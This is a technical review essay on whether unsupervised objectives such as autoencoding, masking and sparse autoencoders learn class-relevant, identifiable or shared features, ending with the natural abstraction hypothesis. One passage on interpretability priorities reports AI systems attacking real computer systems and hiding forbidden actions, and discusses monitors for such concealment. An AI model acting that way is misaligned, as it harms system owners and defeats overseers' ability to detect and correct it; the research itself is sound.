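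The classifier reached 45% accuracy on new images when it used the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when it used the bottom components, which held only 20%. In natural photographs, the top components mostly capture broad areas of light and colour, while lower components capture edges and fine texture. A blurred picture can therefore have a small squared error even if it lacks the details that distinguish two breeds of dog.

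The top components, which explain 90% of the variance, overlap with the bottom components, which explain 20%. The bottom set must also be far larger, because a TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 pixel values and the variance of natural images is concentrated in relatively few directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a typical low-variance direction is more informative than a typical high-variance one. But an autoencoder with a narrow code can keep only a few directions, and the ones that reduce its error most left out much of the class information.

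Balestriero and LeCun also followed deep autoencoders during training. The error fell first along the top components and much more slowly along the bottom ones. Golikov and colleagues derived the same order for linear autoencoders. This order may explain why the features of masked autoencoders keep getting better at predicting classes even after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, long after the reconstructions look good.

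### Background, resolution and the number of classes

To compare datasets, Balestriero and LeCun start from a linear network that both classifies and reconstructs:

$$\lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X\rVert_F^2 .$$

$X$ contains the images as columns, and $Y$ contains their labels, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The classifier $W$ and the decoder $Z$ share the encoder $V$. At $\lambda = 0$, the best encoder is the one that is best for classification alone, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches PCA. If the same encoder is best for every $\lambda$, classification and reconstruction are perfectly aligned.

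Real datasets never met that condition, so the researchers defined a score between 0 and 1. Let each column of $P$ contain the positions of all the images along one principal component, rescaled so that its squares sum to 1, and let $P_k$ contain the first $k$ columns. Then

$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y P_k\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y P\rVert_F^2}.$$

For centred data and classes of equal size, the numerator adds up how far the class averages lie from zero along the first $k$ components, and the denominator does so along all components. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the coordinate with a variance of 4 has the same average in both classes, so $\text{alignment}(1) = 0$. The second component separates the classes, so $\text{alignment}(2) = 1$.

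The researchers calculated the score for seven datasets. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification were well aligned even when the code was only 20% as large as the image. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but only ten. For TinyImageNet, the score rose only in proportion to the size of the code, so full alignment required a code as large as the image.

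Balestriero and LeCun conclude that backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all reduce alignment. The two CIFAR datasets are good evidence for the effect of finer classes. The evidence on resolution is weaker, because TinyImageNet has more classes than CIFAR-100 as well as larger images. An effect of backgrounds would also explain why autoencoders did well on MNIST and badly on PASCAL VOC, since MNIST images have blank backgrounds and nearly all the variation in their pixels comes from the digit.

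The score assumes a linear encoder, decoder and classifier. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the same analysis applies to any sufficiently powerful encoder, throughout training if the decoder is linear and at the start of training if it is nonlinear.

### Equal reconstruction error, unequal accuracy

If class information accounts for very little of the pixel variance, a code could include or omit it with almost no effect on reconstruction. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with autoencoders built from a 34-layer convolutional network and trained on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained some only to reconstruct the photographs. For the others, they attached a linear classifier to the code and also trained the encoder on the class labels.

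Classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90% among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, and their reconstructions looked equally good. A nonlinear probe didn't close the gap, so the plain autoencoders had not simply stored the same information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

This range doesn't measure chance variation between label-free runs, because the more accurate networks had received labels. Still, reconstruction error alone can't identify which code better predicts classes. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was sharper in the single-unit autoencoders of Conde Mendes and colleagues, which could encode only one number. Balestriero and LeCun's larger autoencoders could encode both kinds of information, but training on pixels did little to reward including the information that predicted classes.

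### Why masking can help where Gaussian noise does not

Denoising changes which features reduce the error, and the kind of noise matters. A masked autoencoder divides an image into small patches and hides most of them, typically 75%. The encoder $f$ receives only the visible patches $x_1$, and the decoder $g$ predicts the hidden ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) gives the loss as

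$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_1)) - \hat x_2\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_2$ is a normalised version of the hidden patches. Copying the visible patches doesn't reduce this loss, because the loss doesn't include them.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that in a linear autoencoder, Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel has no effect on how well the code predicts classes, whatever the classes are. The noise adds the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Keeping a direction of variance $s$ then lowers the error by

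$$\frac{s^2}{s+\sigma^2},$$

which is always larger for a larger $s$. The code therefore keeps the same directions as it would without noise. Their scale changes, but a linear classifier can correct for that.

Masking pixels can change which feature an autoencoder keeps. In an image of three pixels, for example, the first might vary on its own with a variance of 3, while the other two always equal each other and have a variance of 1.2 each, for a total of 2.4. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the first pixel, and adding Gaussian noise to the input never changes that.

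If each pixel is now hidden independently 75% of the time and the network is trained to restore all three, the autoencoder keeps the pair. The first pixel can be restored only when it is visible, so keeping it lowers the average error by a quarter of 3, or 0.75. For the pair, one visible pixel is enough to estimate both, and the best linear code lowers the error by 0.96. Masking thus favours structure that several pixels share, which often includes an object's shape, even if that structure has less variance.

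Shared structure doesn't always match the classes. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, especially for small codes. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, masking blocks of pixels made it worse. The best mask size also varied between datasets, so a designer who doesn't know what task the features will be used for can't be sure of choosing a good one.

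Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. Their result on Gaussian noise may not carry over to diffusion models, which are nonlinear and train at many noise levels. Probes on diffusion features score around 60% on ImageNet, so models trained with Gaussian noise can still learn features that help predict classes.

### Probing and fine-tuning a masked autoencoder

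Balestriero and LeCun report that a masked autoencoder reaches an accuracy of about 70% on ImageNet without fine-tuning and 84% with fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on labels. The extra 14 points could come from class information that the features already held in a nonlinear form, from information in an earlier layer than the one probed, or from new features that the network learned from the labels.

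Fine-tuned accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a network learned without labels, because training with labels can make up for poor features. On PASCAL VOC, training the whole network raised the autoencoder's score from 16.0 to 53.8, and weights set by k-means reached 56.6. The 84% is therefore better evidence that masked training provides a good starting point than that the features already contained the class information.

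Part of the gap seems to come from the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues found that in a masked autoencoder with 32 encoder blocks, the best features for classification and several other tasks appeared as early as the 20th block. They suggest that the decoder is too small to reconstruct pixels well, so the last encoder blocks partly do this instead and become less useful for recognising objects. A probe on the final block would then underestimate what the encoder contains.

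Yang and colleagues' own model, Pixio, has a deeper decoder. It also hides larger blocks of four by four patches, because a network can often fill in a single patch by copying from neighbouring ones. Eight extra inputs, called class tokens, collect information about the whole image, although they receive no class labels. The team trained Pixio on 2 billion images from the web, sampling hard-to-reconstruct images more often than easy ones.

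A linear model trained on features from Pixio's frozen encoder predicted the distance to each point in indoor photographs with a root-mean-square error of 0.366 metres. The error was 0.559 metres for a version of DINOv3 with a third more weights, and 0.595 metres for the original masked autoencoder. Pixio also equalled or beat DINOv3 at semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

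These results limit how far Balestriero and LeCun's findings generalise. With the right masking, decoder and data, predicting pixels can produce features that are excellent for geometry and competitive for locating classes within an image. The results don't show that the gap in whole-image classification has closed, because Yang and colleagues concentrated on tasks that need a prediction at every point. Estimating distance and shape may require the pixel detail that a matching objective tends to discard.

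### Present, readable and clustered

Features can contain class information that a linear classifier cannot use. Suppose there are two features, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the class depends on whether they match. Together they determine the class, but a straight line can put at most three of the four combinations on the correct side.

A linear probe can also predict classes accurately when the classes don't form clusters. In the two-coordinate example, the probe is almost perfect, but the uninformative coordinate contributes most of the distance between examples. The root-mean-square distance between two examples is 2.83 if they belong to the same class and 3.00 if they don't. An algorithm that divides the data into two compact groups would therefore split it along the uninformative coordinate.

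If the uninformative coordinate's standard deviation shrinks from 2 to 0.1, the same probe works equally well and the amount of class information doesn't change. But the distances become 0.20 within a class and 1.02 between classes, so the two classes form clear clusters that could be found without labels.

On ImageNet photographs, a linear probe trained on BigBiGAN's features reached 61.3% accuracy, but classifying each image by its nearest neighbours in feature space reached only 43.3%. The probe can give little weight to directions that don't help predict the class, while the distances used to find nearest neighbours include those directions at full weight.

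How much a probe benefits from the network's training depends on what the probe predicts. When *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* compared DINOv3 with an untrained copy, training mattered most for the positions of animals. The untrained features explained at most 31% of the variance in those positions, while the trained ones explained at least 76% for every object. The probe's fixed settings put the untrained features at a disadvantage, but the gap for animals remained after tuning.

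In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) compared the clusters that classification and reconstruction produce. They gave a classifier and an autoencoder the same four-layer convolutional encoder and trained both on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then used t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, to arrange the features of the test images along a line.

The classifier's features formed compact, well-separated class clusters. Related classes also lay close together, with animals apart from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and footwear apart from clothing in Fashion-MNIST, although the labels didn't specify these larger groups. The autoencoder's features formed no clear class clusters, though they grouped somewhat by class on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which the researchers attribute to images in the same class looking alike.

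The difference in objectives explains this. A classifier can lower its error by shrinking variation within a class, and neural collapse is the extreme case. An autoencoder needs that variation to reproduce the image, so its objective doesn't push the features of two different-looking dogs closer together.

The class information may have been present even though these plots show no clusters. Pandolfo and colleagues judged the clusters by eye, and reducing many features to one dimension can hide structure. In Donahue and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, an image's nearest neighbour in an autoencoder's code had the same label 97.6% of the time. The two studies' autoencoders had different architectures, but the result shows that a code trained only on reconstruction can keep images of the same digit close together.

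Features can also form clusters without class labels. *SEMASIA* is mostly a collection of features from 1,697 trained image models, including AIMv2, which learned to predict pixels and text. In AIMv2's features, flowers from two different datasets lie in one region and large mammals from three datasets in another. The text may have named many of these objects, so AIMv2 is weak evidence about what a model can learn from pixels alone. BigBiGAN was trained without text. Classifying images by their nearest neighbours in its features was 43.3% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so images of the same class were often close together.

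## Whether training without labels determines one set of features

Claims about single units, such as the tree and door units in Bau and colleagues' church GAN, mean less if the same training could just as well have produced different units. Features are identifiable if the data and the objective determine them uniquely, apart from stated symmetries such as the order of the units. One line of algebra shows that the features of a linear autoencoder aren't identifiable.

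### One subspace, many codes

Let the encoder be a matrix $E$ and the decoder a matrix $D$, so that the code is $h = Ex$ and the reconstruction is $DEx$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(DM^{-1})(ME)\,x = DE\,x .$$

The encoder $ME$ produces the code $Mh$ instead of $h$, and the decoder $DM^{-1}$ undoes the change. This autoencoder and the original one reconstruct every image identically, so their errors are equal.

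For example, one code might contain the brightness of an image's top half, $t$, and of its bottom half, $b$. Another might contain $t+b$, which represents overall brightness, and $t-b$, which represents the contrast between the halves. The decoder can recover $t$ as half the sum of these two values and $b$ as half their difference. The units of both codes are easy to describe, so a clear description doesn't show that a unit is the only correct one.

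The objective therefore determines which subspace of the data the code keeps, but not the individual features within it. PCA returns particular directions because it also requires them to be perpendicular and ranks them by variance. The single-unit autoencoders had a definite solution because a one-dimensional subspace has only one direction, apart from its sign. The penalty on squared weights that Kunin and colleagues studied narrows the possible features but still allows rotations, because they don't change the sum of the squares.

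This ambiguity affects any name that an investigator gives to a unit, but not what a linear probe can recover from the code, because the probe can undo $M$ with its own weights.

GANs have a similar freedom at the generator's input. If the random numbers in $z$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are the numbers in any rotation of $z$. A generator whose first layer undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities, so no discriminator, however powerful, could distinguish it from the original. This fits Voynov and Babenko's finding that, in a GAN trained on faces, single input coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions. In BigGAN the coordinates were much easier to interpret, so something besides the objective, perhaps the architecture, presumably favoured them.

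### Independent factors and the rotation argument

A powerful nonlinear decoder can undo any invertible change to the code, so a nonlinear autoencoder has even more freedom. One way to restrict it is to require the entries of the code to be statistically independent, like the separate factors that might have produced the data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does roughly this. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes for each image, and training pulls these distributions towards independent Gaussians. One version, the β-VAE, maximises

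$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the distribution of codes for an image, $q(z\mid x)$, is from the independent Gaussians $p(z)$. Researchers hoped this would produce disentangled features, so that changing one factor in the image, such as an object's size, would change only one entry of the code.

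Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that requiring features to be independent isn't enough to determine one set of them. For example, an object's size and angle might be independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proof first converts each value to the standard Gaussian value with the same share of its distribution below it, so a size of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and an angle of 0.6 becomes 0.25. It then rotates the pair, and a rotation of 45 degrees gives about 0.73 and 1.09. Independent standard Gaussians stay independent under rotation. Reversing the first step converts the rotated values back to values between 0 and 1, here 0.77 and 0.86.

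If the size falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the angle stays the same, the new pair changes from (0.77, 0.86) to (0.43, 0.57). Each entry depends on both size and angle. Yet over all objects, the new pair has exactly the same distribution as size and angle, and its entries are also independent.

A generative model based on the new pair can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies. An algorithm that receives only images can't identify the true pair, and a code that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. Infinitely many rotations produce such a pair. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the distribution of images is known exactly.

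The argument needs nonlinear functions when the factors aren't Gaussian. Rotating the evenly spread pair directly would turn a square of equally likely values into a diamond. The entries would then be dependent, because an extreme value of one would force the other near the middle of its range. Linear independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, can use this dependence to recover independent non-Gaussian factors from a linear mixture. No comparable guarantee exists for nonlinear mixtures in general.

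*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data. A particular model may learn the true factors even though the objective alone would allow others.

### More than 12,000 trained models

To find out how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on seven sets of images with known factors. They used six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed sets the random choices in training, including the initial weights. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and a code of ten numbers.

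On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Because of the seed, runs with bad settings often scored higher than runs with good ones. The theorem gives reason to expect differences between seeds, though some of the low-scoring runs may have trained badly.

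The researchers also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. When they used labels to choose a setting and then tried it with a new seed on the same dataset, the resulting model equalled or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time. On a different dataset the figure fell to 59.3%, not far above chance. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples.

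Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and they suggest making any supervision explicit. The supervision can be weaker than a label for every factor. Suppose an algorithm receives pairs of images, along with the information that the two objects in each pair differ in only one factor. If only the size differs, one entry of the true code changes, but both entries of the rotated code change, so such pairs can rule out the rotated code. The order of frames in a video can provide similar evidence, as can experiments in which an agent changes one thing and observes the result.

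### Sparse autoencoders on another network's activations

Identifiability matters in practice because interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list the features of language models. Some hoped to enumerate all of a model's features and check, for instance, that it would never lie. An SAE receives a list of activations $h$ from one layer of the model, computes a code $z$ and reconstructs the activations:

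$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The last term adds up the sizes of the code entries, so training keeps most of them at zero. A TopK SAE drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The code usually has far more entries than the layer has activations. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one entry adds to the reconstruction. Researchers call the set of these directions a dictionary and treat the directions as the model's features.

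Rotating a linear autoencoder's features does not change its reconstruction error, but it can change a sparsity penalty. Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. A dictionary of these two directions has a penalty of 1 when one is present and 2 when both are. If codes could contain negative numbers, a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees would reconstruct the activations equally well, but its penalty would be 1.41 whether one or both directions were present. The original dictionary therefore has a lower average penalty if both directions appear in less than 41% of the cases where either appears.

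Above 41%, the rotated dictionary has a lower penalty, and one of its entries represents the pair. So the penalty favours directions that rarely occur together, whether or not the language model treats them as separate. The loss also has many local minima, so training may not find the dictionary with the lowest loss, as in Plascencia's experiments.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described SAE training as robust after comparing two seeds in several layers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds with larger dictionaries and TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order.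 They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) with those of its partner.

The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 dictionary entries trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so any single run misses interpretable features that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

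In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, of which 64 were active at a time. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They also tried other ways of making the code sparse. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reproduces.

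| How the SAE keeps its code sparse | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty on the sizes of entries | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK at several nested code sizes | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more reproducible SAEs in this comparison reconstructed the activations less well. Reproducibility alone also doesn't make features correct. PCA returns the same directions in every run, but few researchers would consider those directions a language model's concepts.

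Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced their share to about 8% but no further.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that SAEs from different runs learn different directions within the same subspace, much as linear autoencoders do. The leading directions of the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. In a test with artificial data in 32 dimensions, 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

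The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

### Random networks and random directions

If SAE features reflect what a language model has learned, SAEs should give worse results on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations of both versions. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described the feature based on text that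 activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature.

In many settings, especially with the larger models, these interpretability scores were similar for trained and random networks. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random input, the scores fell almost to chance. If a word has the same input each time it occurs, a random network can apparently preserve enough of the structure of text for an SAE to find describable features.

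Features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the share of stable features fell sharply when GPT-2 was randomly initialised rather than trained, although SAE features could still get high interpretability scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

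When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical in practice, TopK recovered 43% of all directions and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. TopK was the most accurate design here but the least reproducible in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, which is another reason to treat accuracy and reproducibility as separate properties.

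Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had partly random weights, using real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. SAEs with such restrictions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. When a single code entry had to predict a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. A third test changed code entries to try to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

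A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, so these dictionaries weren't entirely random. Training made more difference in a stricter test that kept the dictionary completely fixed. The fixed dictionary explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same design. In another design, the fixed dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE, but it matched the ordinary SAE at predicting concepts from one entry, with a score of 0.70. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a given concept by chance.

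### Comparison with labelled probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make it easier to train a classifier on a language model's activations. They collected 113 two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly.

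Both approaches used labels, so the experiment tested whether an SAE's features are a better starting point than raw activations. If each concept corresponds to a few SAE features, those features should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. The researchers varied the number of examples, the balance between the classes and the share of wrong labels.

Most of these tests simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not meaningfully improve average performance under any condition. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text, for example in language.

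This is good evidence against using these SAEs to improve probes for concepts that someone can already label. It is weaker evidence against using them to find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which a probe can't do by itself.

### Replies and changed priorities

Several of these researchers defend a more limited use of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues direct their criticism at the usual tests, and suggest that a design that clearly beats their random versions would be better evidence of real features. Heap and colleagues note that an SAE may correctly describe a random network's simple computation. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs helped remove bias from classifiers, though they point out that each success came from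 a single example.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had more reproducible features. This requires training several SAEs first, and a more consistent dictionary does not show that the language model uses those features. Researchers are still developing SAEs. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new version that averages over turns of a conversation.

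In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes studying a network's own neurons instead. InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret after later architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data. He presents the wider claim in the title as a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers would avoid the ambiguity that a second network adds. A trained network's neurons are already fixed, and rotating them would generally change the network's output because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

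Some of the groups that developed these methods have also changed their goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

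Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what was happening inside a model when it acted. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. A monitor for attacks or concealment doesn't need a unique list of features, because any direction that reliably signals the behaviour will do. It is harder to justify a claim to have checked every feature in a model, since another training run could produce a different list.

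## Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Two networks can have different units and still learn the same concepts. In the earlier example of two codes for brightness, no unit in one code matches a unit in the other, but overall brightness is easy to read from both. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many learning systems, including people and neural networks, learn similar high-level concepts because those concepts reflect structure in the world.

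### How a network might learn "tree" without labels

Wentworth (2020) used this idea in *Alignment By Default* to argue that AI systems might end up pursuing what people want without any special technique. The argument starts with a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation could predict whatever the trees will do, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". Picking out the trees would take a further, complicated rule, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a usable concept. Yet some networks trained without labels, such as the GAN Wentworth used as an example, have a single unit, or a direction across a few units, that tracks trees.

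The proposed explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of all the information about an object that matters far away from it. The exact position of each cell makes no predictable difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air in between masks its effect. A network with limited capacity can't track every detail as a molecular simulation does, so it needs such summaries and should learn them whatever its architecture.

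Such a network can hold a human concept that nobody labelled only if the data contains the corresponding regularity, the training task rewards representing it, the network gives it a simple internal form, and people can find that form.

Researchers can look for a regularity in the data before looking inside any large network. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) measured how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs and derived a layout of the colours from these counts. This layout roughly matched both the layout of human colour perception and the one language models learn from text.

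How much training rewards a feature depends on how much worse the network would do on its objective without it. If a GAN trained on photos of churches never drew trees, the discriminator could easily tell its images from real ones. But GANs simple enough to solve mathematically lose features that are weak compared with the noise, and a narrow autoencoder drops features with little variance, even if those features seem natural to people.

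If a network represents a concept in a simple form, a few of its units should track the concept, and changing those units should change the output. The tree units in Bau and colleagues' GAN partly meet this standard, since removing 20 of them cut the area covered by trees by about half.

The last requirement has the weakest support. Bau and colleagues used human labels to name the units, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds learn different features.

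Even if all four hold for one network, the concept might come from that network's architecture rather than from the world. Testing the hypothesis therefore also requires comparing networks that differ in architecture, objective and data.

### Greenery and human values

A reader of the essay suggested that the tree unit might respond to greenery, because even the grass looked brown in a picture where the unit was barely active. Wentworth replied that if a generator confused trees with green things, the discriminator would use that mistake to identify its images as fake. The reader agreed that the generator must represent trees somehow, but suggested that the representation might be too complicated for any single unit to capture. Wentworth accepted this as plausible. Wentworth's argument therefore supports the claim that training rewards learning the concept, but whether the network represents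 it simply remains open.

A tree detector and a greenery detector may agree on almost all the training photographs and differ only on unusual images, such as bare winter trees or green cars. The same reader raised this problem for human values, which in training data might go together with smiles, dopamine levels or presses of a reward button. A system that pushed one of these signals as high as it could would soon reach situations where the signals no longer agree.

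Values are also a harder case than trees because they are properties of people rather than objects. In the essay, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple internal form of human values, and about a 10% chance that the whole path to a well-behaved system would work. In the comments, he said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are.

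Another commenter argued that concepts depend on the learner as well as the world. Neither people nor convolutional networks seem to have a concept for "head or thumb but no other body part". Both may favour patterns that recur and occupy one region of space. If so, their concepts agree partly because they share these biases.

### A mathematical version and its critics

Wentworth later tried to define natural abstractions as functions of redundant information, meaning information that many parts of a system carry. For example, any small patch of a turning gear shows how fast the whole gear turns, but not the velocity of a single atom far from that patch.

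Critics who reviewed this theory objected that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles always lie on the same side of zero, the position of each reveals something about the other. The same particles may have no redundant information when they are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth answered that the local structure of the universe favours some variables over others, and that it makes no sense to mix distant patches of space into one variable. The critics remained doubtful because physicists often use a centre of mass, which mixes the positions of many particles.

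They also pointed out that information theory ignores how a system encodes what it knows. A securely encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can feasibly read it without the key. This matters for the tree argument, which requires a simple internal form as well as the information. Wentworth agreed that his theory still lacked an account of encoding, and that its theorems concern infinite distances while useful abstractions work over finite ones. For example, a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy.

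The critics worried that almost two years of theory had produced no major experiment. Wentworth replied that he had run small checks on networks trained on MNIST, and that he preferred to find the right definitions before building a defensible proof.

### What similarity measures compare

Most direct tests give two networks the same $n$ inputs and compare how they arrange them. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ closest inputs to each input in both networks and averages the share they have in common:

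$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right| .$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement. For features $u$ and $v$ from the two networks, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(u,v)=\frac{\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(u)\rVert_F\,\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(v)\rVert_F}.$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1 and can give a high score to networks that differ in important ways. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with variances of 4 and 0.26, a network that keeps both coordinates and one that keeps only the uninformative coordinate have a CKA of 0.998, although the second network has no information about the class.

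Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, which is that it can miss differences in how networks arrange whole categories. Suppose that in two networks, the ten nearest neighbours of every photograph show the same kind of object as the photograph itself. The networks could agree on all of these neighbours even if one placed dogs near cats and the other placed dogs near cars.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
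|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | Which inputs lie closest to each input | How larger groups are arranged |
| CKA | Overall arrangement, weighted towards high variance | Features with little variance |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The order of distances between all pairs | How large the differences in distance are |
| Stitching | Whether one network's later layers can use another's features after a simple conversion | Features that the task doesn't need |
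| Unit matching | Whether single units respond to the same inputs | Concepts spread over several units |

The first three measures also ignore rotations. The two brightness codes get perfect scores, because replacing the values for the top and bottom halves with their sum and difference multiplies every distance by the same factor. Two networks could therefore agree perfectly without sharing a tree unit. Huh and colleagues cite work that compared units directly and found "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond to the same pattern across a range of vision models.

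### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

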